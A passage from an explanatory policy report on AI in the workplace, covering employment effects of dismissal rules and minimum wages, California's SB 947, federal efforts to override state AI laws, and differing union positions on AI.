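Economists also worry that making dismissal harder reduces hiring. David Autor, John Donohue and Stewart Schwab studied court rulings that let dismissed American workers sue when their employer had implied that their jobs were secure. They estimated in 2006 that these rulings reduced states' employment rates by 0.8 to 1.7 per cent. SB 947 is much milder, since it leaves employers free to dismiss people for any lawful reason once someone has checked the software's output. The federal bill, with its appeals and tests, would come closer to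 having the kind of effect on employment that they measured.

Minimum standards for a whole industry carry a similar risk. California raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains to $20 an hour in April 2024, under a law that also created a council for the industry. Jeffrey Clemens, Olivia Edwards and Jonathan Meer estimated that the increase reduced employment by about 18,000 jobs. Michael Reich and a colleague at Berkeley found no loss of jobs and a small rise in prices. If Clemens and colleagues are right, a board that raised wages without a rule on automation could speed up the automation it was meant to manage.

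### Federal override of state laws

The Trump administration wants to replace state AI laws with a lighter national policy. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so in March 2026 the administration published a framework that asked Congress to overturn the state laws. According to an April report by Bloomberg Government, the framework left out protection against unsafe or discriminatory AI at work but supported a ban on unauthorised digital replicas of people's voices and likenesses. Bloomberg Government considered immediate legislation unlikely, partly because of the narrow majorities in Congress.

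Congress had not overridden state laws on AI when Newsom signed California's. The day before, Trump had hosted AI executives at the White House and announced what he called a "morally binding" agreement on safety, according to *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (Maxwell, 2026). A dismissed worker could not enforce such an agreement.

The case for a single national rule is reasonable, since a company with staff in 20 states may otherwise need 20 different notices. SB 947 deals with part of this problem within California by exempting employers that give its notice from substantially similar notice rules in most other California laws. But the framework would remove state protections without replacing them with federal equivalents.

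The effect of an override would depend on its wording. One limited to AI would threaten SB 947, but probably not quota laws or fair workweek laws, which apply whether a person or a program sets the target or the schedule. It would not cancel clauses in union contracts, which are private agreements, so workers without a union would lose the most.

### Where unions disagree

Unions have mostly opposed the attempt to bar state AI rules. The Teamsters called an earlier version a "power grab by Big Tech" (Mills Rodrigo, 2025, *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI*). Unions broadly agree that workers should have a say in how employers use AI, but they differ over whether to work with AI companies, seek legislation or rely on contracts.

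The American Federation of Teachers has partnered with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are putting $23 million over five years into free AI training for teachers. The Teamsters have tried to stop driverless trucks by law. California's legislature twice passed their bill to require a human driver aboard, and Governor Newsom vetoed it both times. The unions' approaches differ partly because teachers can use AI to plan lessons and still teach them, while driverless trucks replace drivers.

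SAG-AFTRA, whose members are hard to replace in a production already under way, has put AI terms into every contract it negotiates. The electricians' union has a different interest, because its members build and power data centres. Its president, Kenneth Cooper, wrote in 2025 that AI and the shift to clean energy offered a "historic opportunity" to grow. Other union leaders criticised the Trump framework for speeding up data centre permits, but those permits would bring the electricians work.
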